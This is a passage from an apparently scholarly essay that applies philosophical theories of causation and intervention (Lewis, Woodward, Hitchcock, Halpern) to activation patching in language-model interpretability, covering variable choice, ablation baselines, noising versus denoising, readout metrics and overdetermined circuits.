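| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two routes lead from Suzy's throw to the shattering. The shorter one runs from ST through SH to BS. BH is not on this route, so the test holds it at its actual value, 0, and sets ST to 0. The bottle then survives, so the route is active. The longer route also passes through BH, so the test holds nothing fixed, and the bottle shatters with or without Suzy's throw. That route is therefore inactive, but her throw is still a cause because one active route is enough.

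Billy's throw can affect BS only through BH. No other variable lies between BT and BS, so again there is nothing to hold fixed. When BT becomes 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The successful test concerns a strange situation in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, the bottle is standing there, and his rock still fails to hit it. Lewis wanted to avoid such contrived situations. Before his theory of influence, he proposed quasi-dependence, in which we imagine Suzy making exactly the same throw with Billy absent. The shattering would then depend on her throw, and because the process from throw to shattering is intrinsically the same in both cases, her actual throw counts as a cause too. Holding BH at 0 has much the same effect, since both methods remove Billy's contribution. Lewis gave up quasi-dependence partly because of the case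 of the major and the sergeant. The sergeant's order reaches the soldiers just as it would if the major were silent, so quasi-dependence wrongly counts it as a cause of their advance.

Variables also help with Billy's earlier throw, which was a problem for Lewis's theory of influence. The time of Billy's throw influenced the time of the shattering, but whether he threw has no active route to whether the bottle shattered. Someone still has to decide which pair of variables matters.

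The table contains more than one causal fact about Suzy's throw. Removing it makes no difference to whether the bottle shatters, but it does make a difference once BH is held at 0. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that two events stand in a single relation that deserves to be called *the* causal relation, and thinks that philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be connected. (Cases in which both rocks hit at once, and Joseph Halpern's more general definition, raise further questions about what to hold fixed.)

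### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

So far an intervention has been a replacement of one equation by a constant. Judea Pearl, whose work made this approach standard, defines it that way, and his definition is silent about what brings the replacement about. James Woodward represents the manipulation by a variable of its own, I, and defines it relative to both the variable it changes, X, and the possible effect, Y. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, sets out the four conditions that I must meet:

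1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. For some of its values, X depends only on I and no longer on X's other causes.
3. Any causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

The last two conditions exclude familiar experimental errors. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may make them feel better through the placebo effect. This breaks the third condition, because giving the drug affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug's chemistry. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* (Hoffmann-Kolss, 2023) describes someone with a headache from too much sun who comes into an air-conditioned room to take a painkiller. This breaks the fourth condition, because coming indoors accompanies taking the pill and may be what cures the headache. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle according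 to the air pressure also breaks the fourth condition, so the needle still predicts storms even though it doesn't cause them.

Woodward uses this concept to define influence between types of variables. X directly influences Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. The definition is circular because it uses other causal relations to explain one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, none of the four conditions refers to whether X causes Y. An experimenter can therefore check all four without already knowing whether it does.

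Pearl and Woodward also differ over what to call the effect. In the equation Y := aX + U, Pearl's "causal effect" of setting X to x is the resulting Y, which includes the contribution of U. Woodward's approach fits better with defining the effect as the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X, with the background unchanged. For the sentence about the manager, the patched run's logit difference of 0.5 is an effect in Pearl's sense, and the fall of 2.5 from the original run is an effect in the second sense. Only the fall isolates what the head contributed, and it is defined by comparing two settings of the head.

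### A patched attention head

Let X be the output of one attention head at one token position, and Y the logit difference between "is" and "are". Let I be the instruction to the patching software, either "off" or a vector to insert.

I causes X, since the instruction determines which vector later layers receive. I is also a switch, because once the software inserts a fixed vector, nothing in the sentence or the earlier layers affects X. Many experiments on language models add something to an activation instead of replacing it. They fail the switch condition, because the sum still depends on what the earlier layers computed.

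The third condition holds if the software writes to this head's output and nowhere else. A programming error that also overwrote a neighbouring head would violate it, as would editing the sentence to change the head's output. Replacing "manager" with "managers" changes what the head produces, but it also affects the verb by other paths, such as the weaker channel through layer 15 that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b. The input is therefore a cause of the head's output, but changing the input is not an intervention on that output.

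The fourth condition is of little concern with a single sentence, because the researcher compares two runs on identical input. Across many sentences, however, a common design gives each singular sentence the vector from its plural partner, and vice versa. The inserted vector is then perfectly correlated with the sentence's own grammatical number, which affects the verb through the rest of the network. Suppose that the head adds 1 to the logit difference when its vector is singular and subtracts 1 when it is plural, and that the rest of the network adds 2 for a singular sentence and subtracts 2 for a plural one. The logit difference is then −1 when the inserted vector is singular and 1 when it is plural, so comparing only the patched runs would give the head's effect the wrong sign.

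| Sentence | Vector in the head | From the head | From everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Its own (singular) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Singular | Plural | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Plural | Its own (plural) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Plural | Singular | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Comparing each patched run with the unpatched run on the same sentence isolates the head's effect, because the sentence's other effects cancel. The plural vector lowers the logit difference by 2, and the singular vector raises it by 2. The patched runs alone would suggest the reverse, since "is" leads in them whenever the head holds a plural vector and "are" leads whenever it holds a singular one.

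A patch is an event, although its target is a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under Woodward's definition, even a claim about types of variables depends on interventions that are each "a token occurrence". A variable I taking some value counts as an intervention on X only if it actually causes the value that X takes. In a patching experiment, the software writes one vector into memory at one moment on one run. The possible values of the target variable also include vectors that the head has never produced and never will.

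### Which variables belong in a model

Every verdict in the rock-throwing story depended on the model. If ST and BS are the only variables, there is no BH to hold fixed, so Suzy's throw has no active route to the shattering. Hitchcock's definition therefore requires an appropriate, or "apt," model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several tests of aptness that philosophers have proposed.

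Hitchcock says that the values of different variables should not stand for events that are logically or metaphysically connected. A model of a network should therefore not treat a layer's output and the fifth number in that output as two causes, because the number is part of the output, just as "rr" is part of "Larry" in Lewis's example. Hitchcock also rules out values that "one is not willing to take seriously", such as the Queen of England watering someone's houseplants. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer add that the values should describe things as they are in themselves. Halpern and Hitchcock say that adding variables should not overturn the conclusions drawn from a model, and the two-variable model of Suzy fails this test.

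This last test can give awkward results. Suppose a lamp has a left bulb and a right bulb, and a switch sends the current to one or the other. Filipa flips the switch to the right, somebody turns on the power, the right bulb lights and the room is bright. Most people would say that Filipa's flip affected which bulb lit the room but did not cause the room to be bright, since the left bulb would have made it just as bright.

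Now take F for whether she flips the switch, L and R for whether each bulb is on, and E for whether the room is bright, with the power on throughout:

R := F

L := 1 − F

E := max(L, R)

The actual values are F = R = E = 1 and L = 0. To test the route through R, hold L at 0 and set F to 0. Both bulbs are then off and the room is dark, so the route is active and the flip counts as a cause. But if a single variable represents which bulb is on, there is no second bulb variable to hold fixed. Without the flip, its value changes from "right" to "left" and the room stays bright, so the flip does not count as a cause. A model with only F and E also agrees with common sense, but adding L and R reverses the result. Halpern and Hitchcock's test therefore counts against the F and E model, as it does against the two-variable model of Suzy.

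The range of values matters as much as the number of variables. In the story of the major and the sergeant, the major's order counts as a cause only if "Retreat!" is among its possible values.

Hitchcock later proposed that a model should contain enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. That structure is presumably causal, so a philosopher who wants to define causation in terms of models can't use this test without circularity. The circularity is less of a problem for a practising researcher, but the test gives little help to someone who doesn't yet know the structure.

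A variable can also be unsuitable because an instruction to set it is ambiguous. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a kind that promotes heart disease and a kind that protects against it. A diet that raises the total by 20 units may do harm or good, depending on which kind it adds. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* starts from the requirement that interventions on a variable be well defined. It discusses this example and concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart disease.

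The unit with an activation of 3.7 can show the same fault. Its logit difference was 2a − 5, where a is the activation. Suppose a variable records only whether the activation is above 2. Setting it to "yes" could mean an activation of 3.7, with "is" ahead by 2.4, or one of 2.2, with "are" ahead by 0.6. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if the unit were above 2, 'is' would be ahead" is automatically true, because the unit was above 2 and "is" was ahead. On an interventionist reading it is false, because it has to hold for every activation above 2 and it fails at 2.2. A variable that recorded whether the activation was above 2.5 would avoid the fault, because "is" is ahead at every activation above 2.5.

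### Is causation relative to a set of variables?

Strevens thinks this dependence on models is a serious flaw in Woodward's theory. Woodward originally defined a contributing cause, direct or indirect, relative to a set of variables. If researchers who use different sets of variables can reach different verdicts and all be right, then whether X causes Y depends on someone's perspective.

Woodward replied in 2008 that his definition should have concerned when a model correctly *represents* X as a cause of Y. X is then a cause of Y, without qualification, if a model correctly represents it as one relative to at least one set of variables. McCain explains that this reply works only if anything that counts as a cause relative to one set still counts as a cause when more variables are added.

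Strevens argues that leaving a variable out of a model can make something count as a cause when it isn't one. In his example, an experimenter tests whether bottled water causes heart disease by feeding people salty food so that they drink more of it. Salt hardens the arteries, so heart disease increases along with water consumption. Strevens says that a model without the arteries doesn't show the salt's separate path to heart disease. Feeding people salt therefore counts as an intervention on how much water they drink, and bottled water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding the arteries to the model reveals the separate path, so feeding people salt no longer counts as such an intervention.

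McCain answers that salty food was never an intervention, even in the smaller model. The test is whether heart disease would change if someone varied the salt while keeping water consumption fixed. It would, whether or not the model includes the arteries.

Strevens has a subtler version in which salty food leads some people to drink bottled water and others to drink red wine, which protects the heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that salt adds 2 to a risk score, wine subtracts 4, and half of the salt eaters choose each drink. Salt then raises the score by 2 for the water drinkers and lowers it by 2 for the wine drinkers, so on average it makes no difference. McCain replies that the experimenter could make everyone drink so much water that they have no room for wine, and then vary the salt. The score would change by 2, so salt affects the heart by a path that doesn't go through wine.

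This seems right about both examples. McCain's general conclusion, that no argument of this kind can succeed, is less secure. He concedes that a larger model might include causes of X that the supposed intervention fails to cut off, in which case the intervention would no longer be a switch. He says X would still be a cause of Y, but gives little argument for this.

Hoffmann-Kolss reports Woodward's 2016 view that researchers should choose variables that suit the purpose of their inquiry and have unambiguous effects on one another. This needn't bring back the relativity that worried Strevens. A researcher may choose to study one attention head or a whole layer, depending on their purpose, but the network determines the effects of setting the chosen variables.

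### Apples or no painkiller

Hoffmann-Kolss shows that an unrestricted choice of variables would undermine Woodward's definition itself. In one example, a researcher gives a painkiller to someone with an apple allergy to find out whether headaches influence an allergic rash. An odd variable, D, equals 1 if the person eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise.

| Eats apples | Takes painkiller | D | Rash |
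|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| No | No | 1 | No |

In the top row, eating an apple changes D from 0 to 1 and causes the rash, so D counts as a cause of the rash by a path that doesn't involve headaches. D is also correlated with taking the painkiller, simply because of how we defined it, so taking the painkiller fails Woodward's fourth condition and is not an intervention on the headache. Anyone can construct a variable like D for any proposed intervention on anything that has another cause, so nothing would ever qualify as an intervention. For the patched head, "the subject is plural or the patch is off" would be such a variable.

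Hoffmann-Kolss argues that ignoring correlations that are due to logic alone makes matters worse. Suppose the person has a headache and has taken neither apples nor a painkiller, as in the bottom row, where D is 1. Woodward's test requires the researcher to hold other variables fixed while curing the headache. Once the person takes the painkiller, D can stay at 1 only if they eat an apple, and then they get a rash. The headache would appear to influence the rash when it does not.

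"Eats apples or apple products" is a sensible variable for studying this allergy, so banning every variable with an "or" in it would go too far. Hoffmann-Kolss proposes that an intervention has to be independent of a disjunctive variable only if the things the variable groups together share a causal power that is relevant to the effect. Apples and apple juice share the power to produce a rash in people with the allergy, whereas eating apples and not taking a painkiller share no relevant power. To apply this rule, a researcher must already know something about what causes rashes, but need not know whether headaches cause them.

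Hitchcock's ban on logical connections would be a simpler remedy, but it would require limiting Woodward's fourth condition to variables in the model. The ban would keep D out of any model that already includes the painkiller, whereas the condition, as McCain states it, covers *any* variable that causes Y, whether or not it is in the model. If the condition were limited in this way, whether something counts as an intervention would depend on the model after all.

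There is no agreed list of constraints on variable choice. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that Woodward's theory lacks effective constraints and so cannot explain why an abstract explanation is sometimes better than a detailed one. The theory either fails to prefer the abstract explanation or "systematically overshoots". Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, looks for constraints in scientific practice instead and proposes justifying a choice of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, although the limits on measurement exclude very few variables in a neural network.

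## Choosing where to patch, which value to insert and what to measure

A researcher who has settled on a variable, such as one attention head's output, still has to decide how to patch it, and each decision changes the question that the experiment answers. A complete description of a patch names the input, the site, the inserted value, the components that recompute afterwards, and the readout. The effect is the difference between two runs on the same input:

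effect = Y(x; s ← v) − Y(x)

Here Y(x) is the readout on input x without intervention. Y(x; s ← v) is the readout when the software writes the value v at site s and the chosen components recompute.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) specifies a patch this fully. It examines why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 28 layers, often uses a word that the prompt forbids, such as "Paris" when the prompt tells it to name the capital of France without writing that word.

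| Part of the description | The manager example | Rana's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "The manager" | A question with a ban on the obvious answer |
| Site | One head's output at the last token | Residual stream after layer 26, where the answer begins |
| Inserted value | The head's vector from "The managers" | The stream's vector from the same question without the ban |
| What recomputes | Everything downstream | Everything downstream |
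| Readout | Logit for "is" minus logit for "are" | Probability of the forbidden word |
| Effect | 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5 | +0.24, averaged over prompts where the model had obeyed |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. In the first version of Rana's paper, the software reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified, so the later runs did not match the paper's description. Rana reran all the experiments and now checks that a run with no replacement reproduces the original probability exactly.

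The researcher can also choose which variables recompute after an intervention. In the two-equation model, where Y := X and Z := X + Y, setting X to 5 raises Z from 4 to 10 if Y recomputes, an effect of 6. If the researcher clamps Y at its original value of 2, Z rises only to 7, an effect of 3. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* compares these with the total effect and the controlled direct effect in statistics. The two numbers measure different effects, and neither is more correct.

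### Where to patch

Rana patched the residual stream after each layer in turn, but only at the position where the answer begins. Patching after any of layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. The early layers may still process the ban, because later layers could read it from positions that the patch left unchanged. Patching after the last layer had the largest effect, +0.38, but that result was certain in advance because only the conversion to logits follows, so the +0.24 effect one layer earlier is more informative.

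Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with large sites such as the residual stream and then moving to smaller ones. A result for a large site applies only to the site as a whole. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched several neighbouring perceptron layers at once in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. A peak found by patching layers together therefore doesn't show that any single layer matters that much.

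### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the evidence about these choices comes from one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave unfinished sentences to GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. For example, one sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should complete it with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure for finding the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

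Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out the task, with 26 attention heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using the previous token heads |
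| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carries the signal to the last position and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are disabled |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the change travels only along chosen routes. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence of this kind and replaced a head's activation with its activation on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, which removes the repetition and the original names but keeps the grammar. They measured the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

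Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, so the researchers labeled them name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they labeled these negative name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. One step further back, they found the duplicate token and induction heads. As a check, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average activation. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's.

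### Which value to insert

Each kind of inserted value tests a different contrast.

| Inserted value | Contrast tested |
|---|---|
| Zero | The actual activation rather than zero |
| Mean | The actual activation rather than the average over some set of inputs |
| Noise | The activation with the words intact rather than with their embeddings scrambled |
| Resampled | The activation on this input rather than on another one drawn at random |
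| Matched | The activation on this input rather than on one that differs in a single chosen respect |

(Terms vary. Some authors also use "resample ablation" when the other input is a matched one.)

Setting an activation to zero still assigns it a value, although it looks like the closest equivalent of an event not happening. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that this "completely eliminates the head's contribution", which is right in the sense that the head then adds nothing to the residual stream. But during training the stream usually contained something from that head, and Wang and colleagues observe that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

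Suppose a head outputs 11 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones, and a later layer subtracts 10 to get the readout.

| Value in the head | Readout | Effect on a singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | +1 | – |
| 9 (matched plural sentence) | −1 | −2 |
| 10 (mean) | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | −10 | −11 |

The head's information about grammatical number contributes 2 units, but zeroing the head has an effect of −11, mostly because it also removes the constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both a head's reference mean and its variation around that mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

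Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such values on one scale. Take a matched pair of inputs with activations a and a′, and let m be the midpoint between them. An inserted value v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The actual activation has a dose of +1, the partner's has −1, and the midpoint has 0. In the example, m is 10 and a′ − a is −2, so zero has a dose of −10, far beyond the plural value. Zero is neutral between the two inputs only if the midpoint is zero. The mean isn't guaranteed to be neutral either. It may be close to the average midpoint, but it can still be a large dose for a pair whose two activations are close together. In four language models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of most of the later components they tested changed almost linearly with the dose between −1 and +1. The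 response levelled off below −1, so when zero falls in that range, the effect of zeroing a unit is a poor guide to its effect in normal use.

Zero is a natural baseline when it is the unit's default value. Mueller gives the example of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most features are zero on most inputs, so a value of zero means that the feature is absent. Zero is also the right value for testing what would happen if a head were deleted from the model, since deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero.

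A mean depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because ordinary indirect-object sentences all repeat a name and their average would have preserved that repetition. They computed a separate average for each sentence template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

A matched input offers the most control, but it reveals only components that respond to what the researcher changed. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John" and its position in the opening clause from first to second. If the researcher also swaps the first two names, the answer changes but its position does not. A head that tracks only position can show up in the first comparison but not in the second. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the second mention of the subject revealed at most one of the three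 name movers, whereas changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method they tried.

They also compared two ways of corrupting the second "John": adding random noise to its embedding (the vector that represents the token on entry) and replacing it with "Mary". After each corruption, they restored one head at a time to its activation on the intact sentence. With probability as the readout, word replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of two duplicate token heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head. Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although earlier evidence suggests that it helps. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism. On intact sentences, 58% of the name movers' attention goes to the right name. After word replacement, the same is true for the new answer, but after noise, 26% goes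 to one name and 21% to the other.

Conclusions about whole circuits can also depend on the inserted value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs from which researchers extracted them. With resampled activations, circuits had a small, statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With means, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it reversed in two.

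### An activation that is always 1 or −1

Suppose a readout is y = a², and on real inputs a is 1 or −1, equally often. On this run a is 1, so y is 1.

| Inserted value | Source | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A matched or resampled input | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | The mean, or zero ablation | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | The actual value plus noise of 0.5 | 2.25 | +1.25 |

A researcher who inserted only −1 would see no change in y. Lincroft and colleagues would take that to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but it can't be, since a is the only cause of y. A researcher who inserted the mean, a value that no input produces, would see y drop to 0. Averaging over many runs would not reconcile the two results, because the average effect of inserting resampled values is 0, while the effect of inserting their mean is −1.

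Whether a influences y depends on which values a can take. If it can take only 1 and −1, it does not influence y, because changing one to the other leaves y the same, but if it can also take 0, it does. Woodward's definition requires only that some possible intervention on a would change y, and software can easily set a to 0, so a influences y on his account. Lewis's theory of influence gives the same answer, perhaps more readily, because an activation of 0.9 is a closer alteration of 1 than −1 is, and it would lower y to 0.81.

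These theories seem right about the equation, but y is 1 on every real input, so differences in a between real inputs explain no differences in y. If a is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, y is the same for both. The clearest report includes both contrasts: y was 1 rather than 0 because a was 1 rather than 0, but y would still have been 1 if a had been −1. Someone who wants to delete the unit needs to know the first, while the second is needed to tell whether the model uses the unit to distinguish singular from plural, a question on which a mean ablation alone would be misleading.

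### Noising and denoising

With a matched pair of inputs, the researcher also has to decide which one to run the model on and which one to take the inserted activation from. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the two options in their 2024 guide, calling the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows which are sufficient to restore it.

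The two can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and C is either their logical AND or their logical OR.

| Circuit | C when clean | C when corrupted | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | C falls to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | C stays at 1 | C rises to 1 |

Noising finds both components of the AND circuit, and denoising finds neither. The reverse is true for the OR circuit. Backup heads behave roughly like the second input to an OR. In the effect formula, both experiments use the same site and pair of values, but the input x differs, so all the other activations that A combines with differ too. "Necessary" and "sufficient" therefore mean necessary or sufficient given everything else in that run.

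Denoising a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones. In a hypothetical circuit from the same guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. The head still plays a part in the circuit, as noising it would show.

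Wang and colleagues used noising to search for the circuit, while Zhang and Nanda used denoising in their experiments. This is another reason the two studies might not find the same heads.

### What to measure

GPT-2 small's measured performance on the indirect-object task depends a good deal on the metric. Wang and colleagues report that the model scores the right name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The studies may have used different sentences, but accuracy should be lower than 99.3% if the right name has to beat every other token rather than just the subject's name.

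The readout also affects how large a patch's effect appears. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the only two tokens we consider.

| Logit difference before and after | Probability of "Mary" | Change | Does the leading name change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.6 points | No |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 points | Yes |
| +3 to +5 | 95.3% to 99.3% | 4.0 points | No |

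The head does the same thing in each row. It seems far more important in the second row than in the others when measured by probability, and it matters only in that row when measured by which name scores higher. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference when looking for components, because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is nearly linear in what they add. A yes-or-no readout is better for confirming a finished hypothesis or for testing a claim about an event, such as "Mary" scoring higher than the other name.

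Measuring probability can fail to reveal harmful components. In one of Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a negative name mover could lower this by 0.03 at most, since a probability can't be negative. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was about −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected it when they measured the logit difference instead.

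Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can look like a successful restoration. In the manager example, the logit difference was +3 for one sentence and −2 for the other. If a patch in the second sentence wiped out all information about number, the difference might rise from −2 to 0. By the usual formula, the patch would then have restored 2/5, or 40%, of the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal the damage, which tends to lower the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

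### Patched states that no input produces

The 0 in the example of y = a² is a value that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that patches often produce unnatural states, even when every inserted number comes from a real run. Suppose that the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Patching a single head carries the same risk, since the inserted vector may never occur alongside the other heads' vectors in a real run.

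Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their small example, three units feed a score, and a score above zero means class A. The patch adds the average difference between the two classes to a class B vector.

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
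|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch changes the output from B to A, but it does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural vector. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. The result shows that the patch can control the output, but not that the network normally tells A from B in this way.

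One precaution is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for Gemma 3 and found its patched activations well within the natural range. As a control, it also compared patches at two neighbouring token positions. Both changed the activations by similarly small amounts, but one restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other restored none. General disruption would not easily explain that difference. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automatically flags any activation far from the usual distribution, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect.

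Newer evidence suggests that distance at the site is a poor test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches had succeeded only because of them. Two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these false successes on a task of choosing between "he" and "she", because the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. The measure that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

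Checking the units downstream of the patch worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patched computation while keeping later units within the ranges they have on natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This reliably exposed pathways that pushed individual units outside those ranges, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

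They then applied the test to the same models without planted pathways. When they replaced the whole residual stream at one position with its value from a matched input, none of the successful patches depended heavily on out-of-range activity. For the other standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8%. Searches for a patchable direction that deliberately excluded the main ones produced some suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B. These results are only partly reassuring about ordinary patches from matched inputs, because the test misses most false successes of one kind. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the false successes that involved out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% of those that arose from unusual combinations of ordinary values.

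## Choosing what to hold fixed when more than one cause would suffice

A patch can leave the output unchanged because another component does the same job as the patched one. To find out what the patched component contributed, a researcher has to decide whether the other component should keep its original activation during the test or respond to the patch.

### Two units that are each enough

Suppose two units in the same layer have activations a₁ and a₂, each either 0 or 1, and the readout is y = min(1, a₁ + a₂). On this run both activations are 1. The readout is overdetermined, meaning that two causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone.

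| Test | a₁ | a₂ | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Remove unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Start with both at 0, restore unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Start with both at 0, restore unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The readout would still have been 1 if only one of the units had been active, so it did not depend on either unit's activity individually. It did depend on at least one of them being active, since it falls to 0 when both are silent. As with the OR circuit, restoring one unit from zero shows only that its activity is enough to produce a readout of 1 when the other unit is silent, and on this run the other unit was active.

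Changing the variable a₁ changes y when a₂ is 0 but not when a₂ is 1. That is enough to make both activations direct causes of y in Geiger and colleagues' sense. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would leave both out of the circuit, and without them the circuit would give the wrong readout.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about cases of overdetermination and that these cases are therefore poor tests of a theory. Researchers who map circuits can't set such cases aside so easily, because they have to decide what to include in a circuit.

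### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition of token causation, which he calls actual causality, that can name the pair of units as the cause. One or more variables having certain values is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and situation, if three conditions hold:

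1. The variables actually have those values, and the outcome actually occurs.
2. There are other values for these variables, and a set of further variables (possibly empty) to hold at their actual values, such that making the change would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first two conditions.

Setting only a₁ to 0 leaves y at 1, whether or not we hold a₂ at its actual value, so unit 1's activity alone is not a cause. Setting both activations to 0 lowers y to 0, and neither change is enough alone, so the activity of the pair is a cause. Halpern calls each unit's activity "part of a cause". If the readout were min(a₁, a₂), it would need both units, and each unit's activity would be a cause by itself.

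Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, did not separate these cases. They allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, so one could set a₂ to 0 and then show that y depends on a₁. Halpern illustrates a further difference with an example in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Cause of the deaths on the 2015 definition |
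|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company's dumping |
| 80 kg | Company A's dumping |
| 50 kg | The two companies' dumping together |

Under the earlier definitions, whether company B's dumping is a cause in the 80-kilogram case depends on how much company A *could* have dumped. B's dumping is a cause if A could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. A researcher who applied those definitions to a network would have to decide what values every other activation could take before deciding whether a given activation is a cause.

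### A backup that stays idle

Now suppose that unit 2 can reach the readout only through another unit, b, which unit 1 suppresses:

b := min(a₂, 1 − a₁)

y := max(a₁, b)

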